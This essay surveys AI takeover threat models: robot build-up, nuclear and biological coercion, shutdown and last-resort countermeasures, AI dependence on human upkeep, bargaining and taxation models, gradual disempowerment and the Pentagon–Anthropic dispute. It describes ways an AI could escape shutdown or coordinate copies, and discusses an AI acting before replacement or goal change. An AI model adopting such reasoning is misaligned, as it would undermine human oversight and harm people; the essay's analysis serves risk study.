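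In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, the physicist and science fiction writer Kaveh (2026) accepts that a misaligned superintelligence is possible but objects to the rest of the usual extinction scenarios. Kaveh complains that they spend tens of thousands of words on computer science and two or three vague paragraphs on how everyone dies, and that they treat the world like a chessboard, on which the better player wins even if nobody can predict the moves. Kaveh argues that hauling enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and that nobody could prepare a simultaneous attack on every continent without someone noticing.

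The point about hauling is a strong argument against the date of 2030, but a weaker argument that it will never happen, because a patient AI could take twenty years. The point about noticing works best against an AI that builds in secret, since twenty giant factories and their 100,000 workers are hard to hide. The post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* also admits that a country under an AI's control would be most vulnerable to outside attack while it was building up its robots.

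In *AI 2027*, however, governments know about the factories and want more of them. The AI hides only what it intends to do with them and its preparations for the final attack, which it makes inside laboratories and factories it already runs. Kaveh's objection does little to weaken this scenario, although in it people choose to build the AI's army.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the scenario gives the attacker miraculous technology and the defenders almost none. He points out that medicine in the scenario has cured cancer and ageing by January 2029, so by mid-2030 people might well have a wearable device that makes and injects a treatment for whatever infects them. A robot economy should also let towns make far more of what they need locally, so they could survive the loss of global supply chains. Buterin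 concedes that the medical defences would not cover everything, and mentions mosquito-sized killer drones as one exception.

Buterin also wants people to have their own AI systems, running locally and loyal to them. In the discussion under the forum copy, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo replies that in this ending nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The AI in people's defensive devices might then side with the attacker.

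That answers the proposal about personal AI only if all the important AI systems, including those of small firms and universities, are disloyal and side with Consensus-1. A simple defence such as an air filter also works whether or not any AI is loyal. Buterin's broader point therefore still holds. If robots and medicine improve as fast as the scenario requires, many power holders will have them, and the AI's lead depends on what those others can do by then, not on what hospitals and armies can do today.

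### Getting armies to stand down

An AI that could frighten governments into surrender might not need to defeat their armies. It would need something terrible to threaten them with, and most discussions focus on nuclear or biological weapons.

Pimpale distinguishes public capabilities, which still work when everyone knows about them, from covert ones, which opponents would neutralise if they found out. A nuclear arsenal is a public capability, so its owner can make threats with it. The owner of a secret drone swarm can use it for a surprise attack but can hardly threaten anyone with it, because the threat would reveal the secret. An AI preparing weapons in secret would face the same limit until it had so many that opponents could not neutralise them even if they found out.

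An AI system might instead try to gain control of an existing nuclear arsenal. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that using nuclear weapons will always be a political decision, and notes that Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch them. "Always" is too strong, because later leaders can break that promise. But governments guard these weapons more carefully than anything else they own, and have powerful reasons not to let anyone else launch them.

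Even if an AI controlled one country's missiles, the other nuclear states could still strike back, which has deterred nuclear attacks since the 1950s. According to Pimpale, deterrence fails if one side's leaders can't or won't retaliate, if a first strike destroys their weapons, or if retaliation would not hurt the attacker in a way it cares about. Retaliation could still hurt an AI, even though it has no family or city to lose, because missiles can reach the data centres and power stations it depends on.

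A biological threat would not require an arsenal, but the AI would have to convince governments that the weapon existed and worked. The surest way would be to use the weapon, but governments would then have little reason to trust the AI to spare them if they obeyed.

In RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon (2025) examined whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate damage to the climate. They could not rule out extinction, but found it extremely hard to bring about because people are so numerous, widely scattered and adaptable. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000. The AI would have to want extinction, get control of important physical systems, persuade or deceive people into helping without being caught, and keep itself running after its maintainers were dead.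 They also suggested that most attempts would take long enough for people to notice and respond.

This is some comfort about extinction but very little about catastrophe, since an AI could fall short of RAND's standard for extinction and still kill billions. It also has almost no bearing on whether an AI could gain control. Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) defines defeat as people being "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". Enslaving people, unlike killing them, requires someone or something to spend every day watching them, giving them orders and responding when they disobey.

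The 2026 war with Iran is a recent example of how little bombing can achieve by itself. The United States had overwhelming air power and AI to help plan its attacks, but Arquilla (2026) judges in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that strategic air power failed yet again.

The best example on the other side is Japan in 1945. After two atomic bombs and a Soviet invasion of Manchuria, the emperor announced Japan's surrender, and millions of soldiers laid down their arms, including large undefeated armies in China. The Americans then governed through the existing Japanese ministries. A threat of destruction can therefore bring a whole country under control at once, if someone there can order everyone else to stop fighting and the attacker leaves that person in place. But Japan had already lost its navy and most of its large cities, and it surrendered to a government that could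 send an occupying army. About 400,000 American troops were in the country by the end of the year.

We can use those troops to estimate how many robots an AI would need for the same job. There was one American soldier for every 180 of Japan's roughly 72 million people. Ruling eight billion people at that ratio would take about 44 million robots, provided every government cooperated as well as Japan's did. Controlling hostile populations takes more. James Quinlivan's *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995) found that the hardest cases had taken about 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants. At that ratio, ruling the whole world would take 160 million robots.

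If factories were making 10 million capable humanoids a year at the end of 2030, and output doubled every year after that, they would have made 44 million more by about the end of 2032 and 160 million by the middle of 2034. Cameras and drones might reduce the number needed. The robots would all have to obey the AI and be able to police a city, which no humanoid can do today. Their owners would also have to keep building them for years without finding out whose orders they would follow.

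## An AI that still needs people: shutdown, upkeep and trade

While an AI waited for people to build it 160 million robots, they could switch off the computers it ran on. This is probably the most common objection to the idea of an AI takeover, and a good one. Premise 5 is that the AI can survive without the consent of those it rules, and no AI in December 2026 could do that.

### What an AI runs on

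The largest AI data centres use a gigawatt of electricity or more, about as much as a big nuclear reactor produces. People control everything these data centres need, though they already use software to run much of it.

| What the AI needs | Who controls it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Power companies, and the data centre's owner, who has backup generators | The chips stop, at the latest when the generators run out of fuel |
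| Cooling | The data centre's staff | The chips overheat within minutes and shut down |
| Network connections | Telecoms companies | Copies keep running but cannot reach the outside world |
| Repairs | Technicians and suppliers of parts | Capacity shrinks over weeks and months |
| New chips | A few companies, mostly in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States | Capacity shrinks over years |

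The supply of chips depends on especially few companies. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all the best AI chips. The research group AI Impacts estimates that a chip lasts about five to seven years. If chips lasted six years and their ages were evenly spread, an AI that got no new ones would lose a sixth of them each year and half within three years.

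A single building is easy to switch off, and one that uses as much power as a city is hard to hide. AISI shut down its hacking tests within about an hour of noticing something odd. OpenAI could presumably have stopped its agents just as quickly when it first had the chance in late May, well before they broke into Hugging Face. In both cases, the outcome depended on whether people saw a reason to shut the systems down.

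### Why people might not switch it off

Companies run each popular model in several data centres at once, as Vox points out, so switching off one data centre wouldn't stop the model. A developer can still stop all the copies on computers it controls, but not stolen copies or copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. The people running those copies would each have to agree to switch them off, or a government would have to find them.

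People may also depend on the AI too much to stop it. The users who got OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o had lost little more than a companion or a writing aid. Switching off a model that ran hospital schedules, bank payments and military supplies would do serious damage. Gruetzemacher (2026), in a framework for handling loss-of-control incidents, counts an AI as out of control when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. By that definition, an AI could be out of control even if people knew how to switch it off.

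Suppose shutting down the leading models would cost the world $1 trillion, and leaving a hostile AI running would cost $100 trillion. Shutting them down is worthwhile if the chance that the AI is hostile is above 1%. But an official who shut them down whenever the chance was 2% would be wrong 49 times out of 50, at a cost of $1 trillion each time. Most officials who did this would lose their jobs before they shut down an AI that was actually hostile.

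RAND has tested how officials might behave in such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which current and former American officials and policy analysts played the president's security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. The scenario then moved forward a week, and the players learned that the attackers were AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents had spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

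The players first had to decide whom to blame. If China had launched the attack, they wanted to prepare for war. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's help in locking down networks, and they thought they could hardly do both. They also wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines without shutting down everything, but concluded that the government had little ability to do so, because it did not know which systems were most at risk and would need the cooperation of the companies that owned them, some of which were foreign. Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

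*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes similar problems in Germany, France and the Netherlands. In the fictional scenario, criminals used an AI model that the government had promoted and paid for, so acting against its developer meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. The officials had no agreed threshold for declaring a crisis and spent time arguing over whether they were in one. They also had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous the model was. When a rival released an equally capable open-weight model, they lost the influence they'd had over the first developer.

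These exercises are better evidence about governments than about AI. RAND's scenario assumed that the agents could spread across the world in a week, and the players had two hours to respond to events they had never planned for. Governments can fix some of this by planning. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) calls for ways to contain an AI quickly and for coordination across industries and borders. China may be moving toward such planning. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) reports that Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that the country should prepare for AI emergencies.

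### Measures of last resort

If local shutdowns failed, a government might consider more drastic measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three with worldwide reach that the United States might try on its own.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, which produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 of them, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then, the pulse might wreck the power grid that people need while the walls of a data centre protected the chips inside. The explosions would also look like the start of a nuclear war to other nuclear states, which might respond by launching their own weapons.

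Shutting down the internet would be less violent but hardly more practical. Its designers built it to keep working when parts of it fail. It has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Physically disconnecting it would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites in many countries. Even if they succeeded, they would only have contained the AI, and people would then have to remove it from each computer without using the internet to coordinate.

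Vermeer's third option is to fight the AI with other software. One kind of program would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the AI needed, and another would search for copies of the AI and delete them. Nobody has built either, and both might get out of control. But people could give the search program whole data centres to run on, while the AI would have only the computers it could seize.

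Vermeer concludes that none of these measures is reliable and that governments should focus on prevention and advance planning. That seems right for the AI in the paper, which has already spread worldwide and can survive without human maintainers. An AI that still needed technicians and power companies would be much easier to stop. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, but says they would probably be better wherever people could identify the target.

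### When an AI would no longer need people

The off switch would stop being a threat once people no longer ran anything that the AI depended on. Under a strict test that Cotra proposed in January 2026, a population of AI systems is self-sufficient if it would keep making copies of itself indefinitely even if every person died. The AIs would need robots to repair power stations, mine quartz, make chips from it and build new data centres. These robots and the factories would have to be in place already, because knowing how to do the work would not be enough.

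Cotra thinks an AI could plausibly take over the world and keep control before it was self-sufficient, while people still did important physical work for it. Many rulers have depended on other people's labour in this way. In the 1780s about 30,000 white colonists in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, lived off the labour of nearly half a million slaves. The colonists could not have run the plantations themselves, yet they and their predecessors had kept control for about a century before the revolt of 1791. The slaves' labour gave them power over their owners only once they could refuse collectively to work. An AI in the colonists' position would need some way to stop its workers from organising, and it could not rely on their consent.

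An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself, because the power would fail and nobody would replace the chips. AI Impacts makes this point in response to the fear that everyone might die in the same second. The AI might expect to work out how to do these jobs afterwards, but it would be risking its future on skills it had never tried. If it practised first, people would be much more likely to notice, because a chip factory is easier to see than a hidden goal. This argument assumes that the AI cares about the future. It also does not rule out an AI that destroys the economy by mistake, or one with a short-term goal that does not require it to survive.

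In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree about when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it could happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree partly about robots. Cotra suspects that today's humanoids are not very useful mainly because their software is not good enough, which could change quickly. Lee thinks that their bodies are also inadequate, especially their hands, and that they break down too often. Even simple robots have spread slowly. Six years earlier, Lee reported on small delivery robots that worked well on a university campus and seemed about to appear everywhere, but they still haven't.

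Lee also expects machines to leave many small tasks for people. If a robot can do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be there to do the other 1%. Chip factories depend on thousands of specialists who know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if all of them vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, even with their textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because chips are so profitable, and that more capable AI would need less of it because it could learn by trial and error.

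Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to keep today's AIs running. Suppose the true number is 30 million. It would have to halve 15 times to fall below 1,000, which would take seven and a half years at one halving every six months, or 30 years at one every two years. That fall would matter even though the number was still above zero, because an AI that needed 30 million people would need the cooperation of large parts of society, while one that needed 1,000 might get by with people it had bribed, threatened or won over. Nobody has measured how many people AI depends on, and Cotra suggests mapping the whole chain of production and tracking the number each year.

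### Thompson's case that robbing people would not pay

Even an AI too strong for people to stop might be better off leaving them with something. Thompson, who revised this argument in June 2026, starts with an AI that cares only about making paperclips and needs zinc that people own. Thompson then supposes that people lose their defences one at a time.

1. People can still punish the AI by, for example, cutting its electricity or internet access. The AI would gain most by stealing zinc and getting away with it, less by buying it, and least by stealing it and being punished. People will punish a theft only if doing so costs them less than the theft itself. If the AI expects them to, it buys the zinc.
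2. People can no longer punish the AI, but they can move to the territory of an equally strong rival. If the AI takes everything, they leave, so it takes only part of what they have.
3. There is no rival to flee to. This is the case of Olson's encompassing interest, in which a patient AI taxes people so that they go on mining.
4. The AI has only one chance to take anything, so future taxes don't interest it. People protect themselves by mining only enough zinc for their own needs. To get more, the AI has to pay in advance.

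Thompson concludes that people lose everything only if they cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI cares little about the future.

The third step matters most for an AI that rules the world. Suppose people produce 100 units a year. The AI can take 60 every year as a tax, or take all 100 once and get nothing afterwards. Let *d* be the value to the AI of a unit next year compared with a unit now. The tax is then worth 60 + 60*d* + 60*d*² + … = 60/(1 − *d*), which is more than 100 if *d* is greater than 0.4. An AI would therefore prefer the tax even if it valued next year's income at half of this year's.

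Thompson expects an AI to be far more patient than that, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. It might even promise to limit its taxes so that people would work harder. Thompson also warns that training AI to care only about the short term, as some safety researchers recommend, could make a powerful AI more likely to take everything at once.

Even an AI that planned centuries ahead could do better by taking everything now. It would if it expected only a one-in-three chance of still being in charge next year, because *d* would then be at most 0.33. Fast growth could also lower *d*. If the AI could use stolen materials to build machines that tripled in number every year, one unit now would become three by next year, so *d* would again be about 0.33. The tax could then match seizure only if people's output also grew very quickly. The faster industrial growth that believers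 expect would therefore weaken people's protection.

Human rulers have behaved this way. King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo Free State as a private possession from 1885 to 1908. He had no rival there and should have wanted to keep the population productive. But he knew that rubber plantations elsewhere would soon bring prices down, and he pushed for as much wild rubber as possible before that happened. The death toll is uncertain but probably ran into the millions.

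The Congo also shows a flaw in the fourth step, which Thompson based on the economist Peter Leeson's study of traders and bandits in west central Africa shortly before colonial rule. Villagers could make banditry unprofitable by producing little until someone paid them. But Leopold's agents later forced villagers to produce rubber by holding their families hostage until they brought in enough. Refusing to produce gives people power over an AI that can only steal, but much less over one that can punish them for refusing.

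### If machines could do the work better

Thompson's argument fails once machines can use the same land, energy and materials better than people can. In the example, the AI gets nothing after it takes everything. But if its machines could take over the mines, it would still have an income, *s*. The tax is then the better choice only if *d* is greater than 40/(100 − *s*).

| What the AI's machines would produce each year after it took everything | How much it must value next year's income for the tax to be better |
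|---|---|
| 0 | more than 0.40 of this year's |
| 20 | more than 0.50 |
| 40 | more than 0.67 |
| 50 | more than 0.80 |
| 60 or more | the tax is never better |

Machines would need to produce only 60 units to replace people, because people keep 40 of the 100 they produce. At that point, no amount of patience would protect anyone.

Thompson's answer relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour the AI can mine ten units of zinc or solve 100 research problems, while a person can mine one unit or solve one problem. To mine a unit of zinc, the AI gives up solving ten problems, while a person gives up only one. The AI therefore does better if it sticks to research and buys zinc from people.

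This is correct if people keep the mine and the AI can only trade for what comes out. An AI strong enough to take the mine would compare what people and machines could each produce there, after subtracting what each needs to keep going. Horses could still pull ploughs after farmers had tractors, but they ate crops from land that farmers could use for something else. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in the late 1910s to about three million by 1960.

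Thompson's model is therefore most reassuring about AI that cannot yet replace people. Even then, it suggests only that people would keep some of their property, not that they would stay in charge. In the third step the AI already rules the world and sets the taxes, so someone who believes in AI takeover could accept the whole model. Thompson says the same logic would apply if the AI enslaved people, since a patient owner would give them food, healthcare and education if that made them more productive.

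### An AI that both needs and fears people

Bales argues that an AI would have the strongest reason to control people if its abilities fell in a middle range, the "Goldilocks zone". It would then be strong enough to control people but would still need their labour and have to worry about what they might do. A weaker AI could not control them, and a much stronger one might not bother, because it would have little to gain from their work and little to fear from their resistance.

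If AI improves gradually, it will probably pass through this zone. But the zone might not exist, because any AI able to control people might also be able to do without them. Or it might be brief, and people could lose control for a time, then regain some freedom when the AI stopped caring what they did. They would still be in danger, since an AI with no use for people would have no reason to avoid harming them. Abilities may also develop unevenly. An AI that was excellent at hacking and persuasion but had no good robots would stay in the zone until the robots improved, which evidence from 2026 suggests could take many years.

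Even in the zone, force might not be the best way to get people's labour. Bales compares the AI to a country that wants what its neighbour produces. War is expensive and the attacker may lose, so trade is often better. An AI that attacked people would give them a reason to shut it down, and they could use other AI systems to help. Trade might also make people less hostile, because both sides would lose by ending it. Research on countries gives this idea mixed support. A study Bales cites found that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but that trade with many countries can make it more likely, because each country then depends less on any one partner.

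Matthew Barnett, who studies the economics of AI, has taken this reasoning further in online discussions, arguing that even a misaligned AI would usually do better to get rich within the law than to try to take over the world. War wastes resources, and the AI might lose. If people were so weak that it was certain to win, they would be no threat to it, so it would gain little by fighting them. Barnett also doubts that one AI would ever be powerful enough to have this choice, since a single person, company or state rarely holds more than 80% of the power in any field. Barnett instead expects AI systems to compete and make deals under laws inherited from people, who would keep their property and many of their rights.

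Economists and political scientists who study war use a simple model that supports part of this. Suppose an AI and humanity are dividing 100 units of resources. A war would destroy 20 of them, and the AI would have a 70% chance of winning the other 80. On average, fighting would leave the AI with 56 units and humanity with 24. Both would do better under any peaceful division that gives the AI between 56 and 76 units.

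But the terms depend on each side's chance of winning a war. If the AI had a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only one unit, people could expect about one unit from fighting, and the AI would never need to offer them more than about two. Even if Barnett is right that there would be no war, humanity could end up with almost nothing and no say in what happened next.

Several people made further objections to Barnett's argument. The losses from a war might seem trivial to an AI that hoped to use the resources of the whole solar system. Even if people were weak, they could still be a threat because they might build another AI with different goals. And throughout history, groups with more military power have often taken what they wanted, whatever the law said.

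Two sides can also end up at war when both would prefer a deal. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that the usual causes of such wars are especially likely between people and AI. One is poor information. Nobody can measure an AI's abilities precisely or see what it is thinking, so the two sides may disagree about who would win and therefore about what deal would be fair. The other is the power-shift problem, which would make an AI's promises as hard for its opponents to believe as for its allies. People who expected the AI to grow much stronger might switch it off while they could.

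The AI might be in a hurry too. If its developers were about to replace it with a new model, or were close to finding a way to change its goals, it would soon lose any advantage it had and might decide to act at once. Barnett considers this a much better argument than most for expecting a violent takeover. Barnett proposes giving AI systems legal rights and a recognised way to pursue their aims, so that they have less reason to rebel. An AI would still have to trust governments to respect those rights later, when they might be better able to control it.

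## Control that is handed over, not seized

People might also give AI control gradually, without a war or a bargain. A bank might let AI approve loans because a competitor's AI does it in seconds, and an army might let AI run its air defences because missiles arrive within minutes. Each decision makes sense to whoever makes it, but after enough of them, every power holder might be unable to act without AI.

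### Why defence against AI might require AI

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, compares AI to cars, which the police need because criminals drive them. The argument has five steps:

1. AI will find software flaws, commit fraud, spread propaganda and steer drones faster than people can respond.
2. Software developers, auditors and police will therefore need AI to protect the public.
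3. Eventually every army will depend entirely on AI to defend it against other armies' AI.
4. Companies train AI in broadly similar ways, and the training could easily give it reasons to undermine human control.
5. If the American and Chinese armies' AIs were both misaligned, they might work together to remove both governments, even if their goals differed.

Software developers have already reached step 2, since they now need AI to find and fix flaws before attackers' AI finds them.

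Cotra thinks the situation would be dangerous even if no AI were misaligned. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a few months' lead could make every other company's AI useless against the leading company's. People would then have to rely on the leading AI, such as Claude, for protection against that same AI. If it followed the chief executive's orders, a government that used it would in effect be staffed by double agents. The company could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons.

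Dependence on a product leads to control only if the buyer can't easily switch and the product, or its maker, might act against the buyer. The police can't do without cars, but Ford doesn't run the police, because they can buy from another manufacturer and a car has no aims of its own. A misaligned AI, by definition, might act against its buyers. Whether they could switch depends on how far the leading AI is ahead of its competitors.

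The first three steps also assume that simpler defences will not be enough, though some work well. A bank can hold large payments for a day, and Ukraine's grid operators kept hackers out by running substations by hand. But these measures take time, which an army under attack may not have.

One remedy would be to keep several companies evenly matched, but Cotra points out that a closer race leaves less time for safety. Cotra is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants it, and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. An outside body would check that companies followed both rules. The sales rule would stop a company from keeping a superhuman AI to itself, but it might also lead most of the world to buy the same model, which would make things worse if that model were misaligned.

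Linch, a commenter on the essay, thinks governments are more likely to take over the companies, partly or completely, and decide what the AI should be loyal to. That would deal with a chief executive who had too much power, but a misaligned model would keep its goals after the takeover.

### Why institutions might stop answering to people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control without any AI planning it. In their view, voting and consumer choice are part of why economies and states serve people, but a less visible reason may matter more, which is that these institutions cannot function without people. States need taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and many introduced public schooling and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated armies.

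AI could end this dependence. Suppose a state gets 80% of its revenue from taxing people's work. If half of the workers go on strike, it loses 40% of its revenue. Once AI does most of the work and taxes on people's work bring in only 10% of revenue, the same strike costs the state 5%. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to oil-funded countries, whose governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and give less attention to everyone else.

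Fixing one part of the problem can make another part worse. If the state taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people could afford to live, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make the process hard to stop, because firms and countries that keep people in charge will fall behind those that don't. In the milder outcome, people are well off but have little say in decisions. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs.

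The argument assumes that AI will replace people in nearly all work, including soldiering, and that votes and laws will then matter little. The second assumption is doubtful. Most pensioners neither work nor fight, yet democracies spend a great deal on them because they vote. Norway has earned huge sums from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy. Neither example settles the matter, because today's workers expect to draw pensions themselves, and Norway, like every state so far, still needs people to work.

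Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this one show a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. They include feedback that speeds up the slide but none that slows it. People also react to what they expect, as when customers who fear a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Jedlička therefore thinks the prospect of very powerful AI could cause a political upheaval before the AI exists.

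This is a good reason to doubt that the slide would be smooth. The opposition might not win, though, and a lot would depend on when it started. Workers have far more power if they strike while the economy still needs them than if they wait until AI has replaced them. Protesters in one country might also only make that country weaker than its neighbours, which is why Kulveit and colleagues think limits on AI would need international agreement.

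### When would one system be in control?

Handing control to AI systems does not by itself put anyone in particular in charge. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a risk that involves many agents, with no single agent causing a decisive event. Whether one ruler controls the institutions that depend on AI depends on what their AI systems have in common.

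| Situation | What the institutions share | Does one system control them? |
|---|---|---|
| Many institutions use one model, each for its own purposes | A supplier and the model's faults | No |
| One model pursues one purpose in all of them | The model's goal | Yes, once they can't do without it |
| They use many different models that have no common purpose | Pressure to compete | No, but people may have lost control anyway |

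Institutions do not come under common control just by using the same AI model. Two companies suing each other might both use Claude, with one copy arguing for each side. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Many organisations relied on this one supplier, but the failure gave nobody power over them. Faults in a widely used AI model could cause an even larger accident of this kind, but that would not give anyone control either.

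For the copies to act as one ruler, the model would need a goal of its own that stayed the same whatever each customer told it to do. It might not have one, since different instructions were enough to set Anthropic's copies against one another. The copies would also have to coordinate. They could exchange messages, as OpenAI's agents did, or each could wait for the same public event before acting, relying on the others to think alike. Copies on isolated military networks might have only the second option. The institutions would also have to give the copies authority over something important, such as payments or weapons, and not notice how they used it.

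The developer could cause all this by accident. Customers of a popular model get new versions from one company, often automatically. If a misaligned AI helped to train the next version, it might pass on its own goal, and the customers would install that version themselves. But the AI would first have to solve the alignment problem, as it would to build any successor.

The power this would bring depends on the model's market share. Suppose a large illegal payment needs approval from AI systems at five institutions that chose their suppliers independently. The chance that all five use the most popular model is about 3% if it has half the market (0.5^5) and 59% if it has 90%. Governments that buy AI centrally would raise both figures. Institutions can't check one another if the same misaligned AI does the checking in each of them.

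No model was in that position in late 2026. Jedlička says that seven American technology giants and a handful of other corporations control leading AI research, with a parallel effort in China. Cotra finds ChatGPT and Claude "fairly interchangeable". Chips come from far fewer suppliers, and TSMC can withhold them, but that doesn't let it make decisions for the people who use them.

If institutions used many different models with no common purpose, people could lose all their influence without the world becoming a singleton, because a market is not an agency that can decide to stay in power. So even if Kulveit and colleagues are right, it does not follow that one AI would rule. Their scenario would make a later seizure of power easier, though. If machines had already replaced soldiers and workers, an AI that wanted to rule would only have to defeat the other AIs or make a deal with them.

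### Why better AI may not mean more powerful AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI behind these arguments in *AI as Normal Technology*, an influential 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" in the way electricity and the internet are, so its effects could still be enormous. But they expect those effects to take decades, because inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and getting organisations to adopt it are separate steps, each with its own delays. They expect people and organisations to stay in control throughout, with more and more human work consisting of supervising AI.

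The dispute is largely about whether a more capable model will also be more powerful. As *Existential and/or Normal Technology* explains, people who worry about superintelligence tend to assume it will, so they concentrate on the danger of losing control of such a model. Narayanan and Kapoor think a model's power depends on what people connect it to and allow it to do. For example, an AI that can plan a perfect bank robbery can't move any money if the bank never gave it access. They conclude that laws and organisations can limit a model's power even if nobody can limit how capable it becomes.

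Narayanan, in slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, gives the example of factories, which had to reorganise to make good use of electricity. Radiology is another example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, yet projections show the profession growing for decades. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), similarly doubt that AGI would lead to a bureaucracy without people.

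*ai is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts their point that organisations adopt new technology slowly where safety is critical, but argues that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. That may be true, but a technology can transform human life, as farming did, without controlling it.

The events of 2026 are a bigger problem for them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They also paid too little attention to what AI might do during development and testing. They still think the incidents fit their expectation of gradual change, because the agents were bad at hiding what they had done and became notorious long before they could do serious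 harm.

By November, their position had moved somewhat closer to that of the people they disagree with. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than its abilities will. When they had agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers. They see a widening gap between how well AI does such work and how well it does tasks whose results are easy to check.

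Slow adoption is a serious obstacle to a sudden takeover, because an AI can't exploit access that nobody has given it. It offers less protection against people gradually handing over control, which could still happen over thirty years. By then, everyone who remembers how to do the work without AI could have retired. Supervisors who couldn't do the work themselves, and who needed a second AI to review the first one's output, would have little real control despite their formal authority.

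Kapoor and colleagues offer a partial answer to this. They describe resilience as the most neglected defence against AI's dangers and want it to become central. A resilient hospital could keep treating patients if its AI failed, so it could also switch off an AI it no longer trusted. But resilience costs money every year, and the competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe would tempt hospitals and governments to save that money.

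### What the Pentagon did about a supplier it did not trust

Governments don't always accept dependence. GPS is free and works well, but China and the European Union each spent many years building their own navigation satellites, partly because the United States could cut them off in a war. Ukraine's army could not wait that long to replace Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service. In 2022 Musk refused to switch on coverage near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, but Ukraine kept using Starlink because it had nothing as good.

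The most important case involving AI is the American government's dispute with Anthropic. The Defense Department began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded in February and March 2026. They declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, told every federal agency to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it.

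Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August the California court struck down one of the two designations as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety, and blocked the wider bans. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about overly constrained models "shutting down unexpectedly and thus causing important military operations to fail". Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic asked the full court in October to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

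This case is some evidence that states would notice if they were handing over control. The government saw that a supplier might limit what its army could do, and it acted within months, even though it was fighting a war and Claude was among the best models available. It may even have reacted too strongly. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had called the decision "a spectacular overreach" at a hearing in May. A company that openly tried to use its AI to give orders to Washington would presumably get a harsher response.

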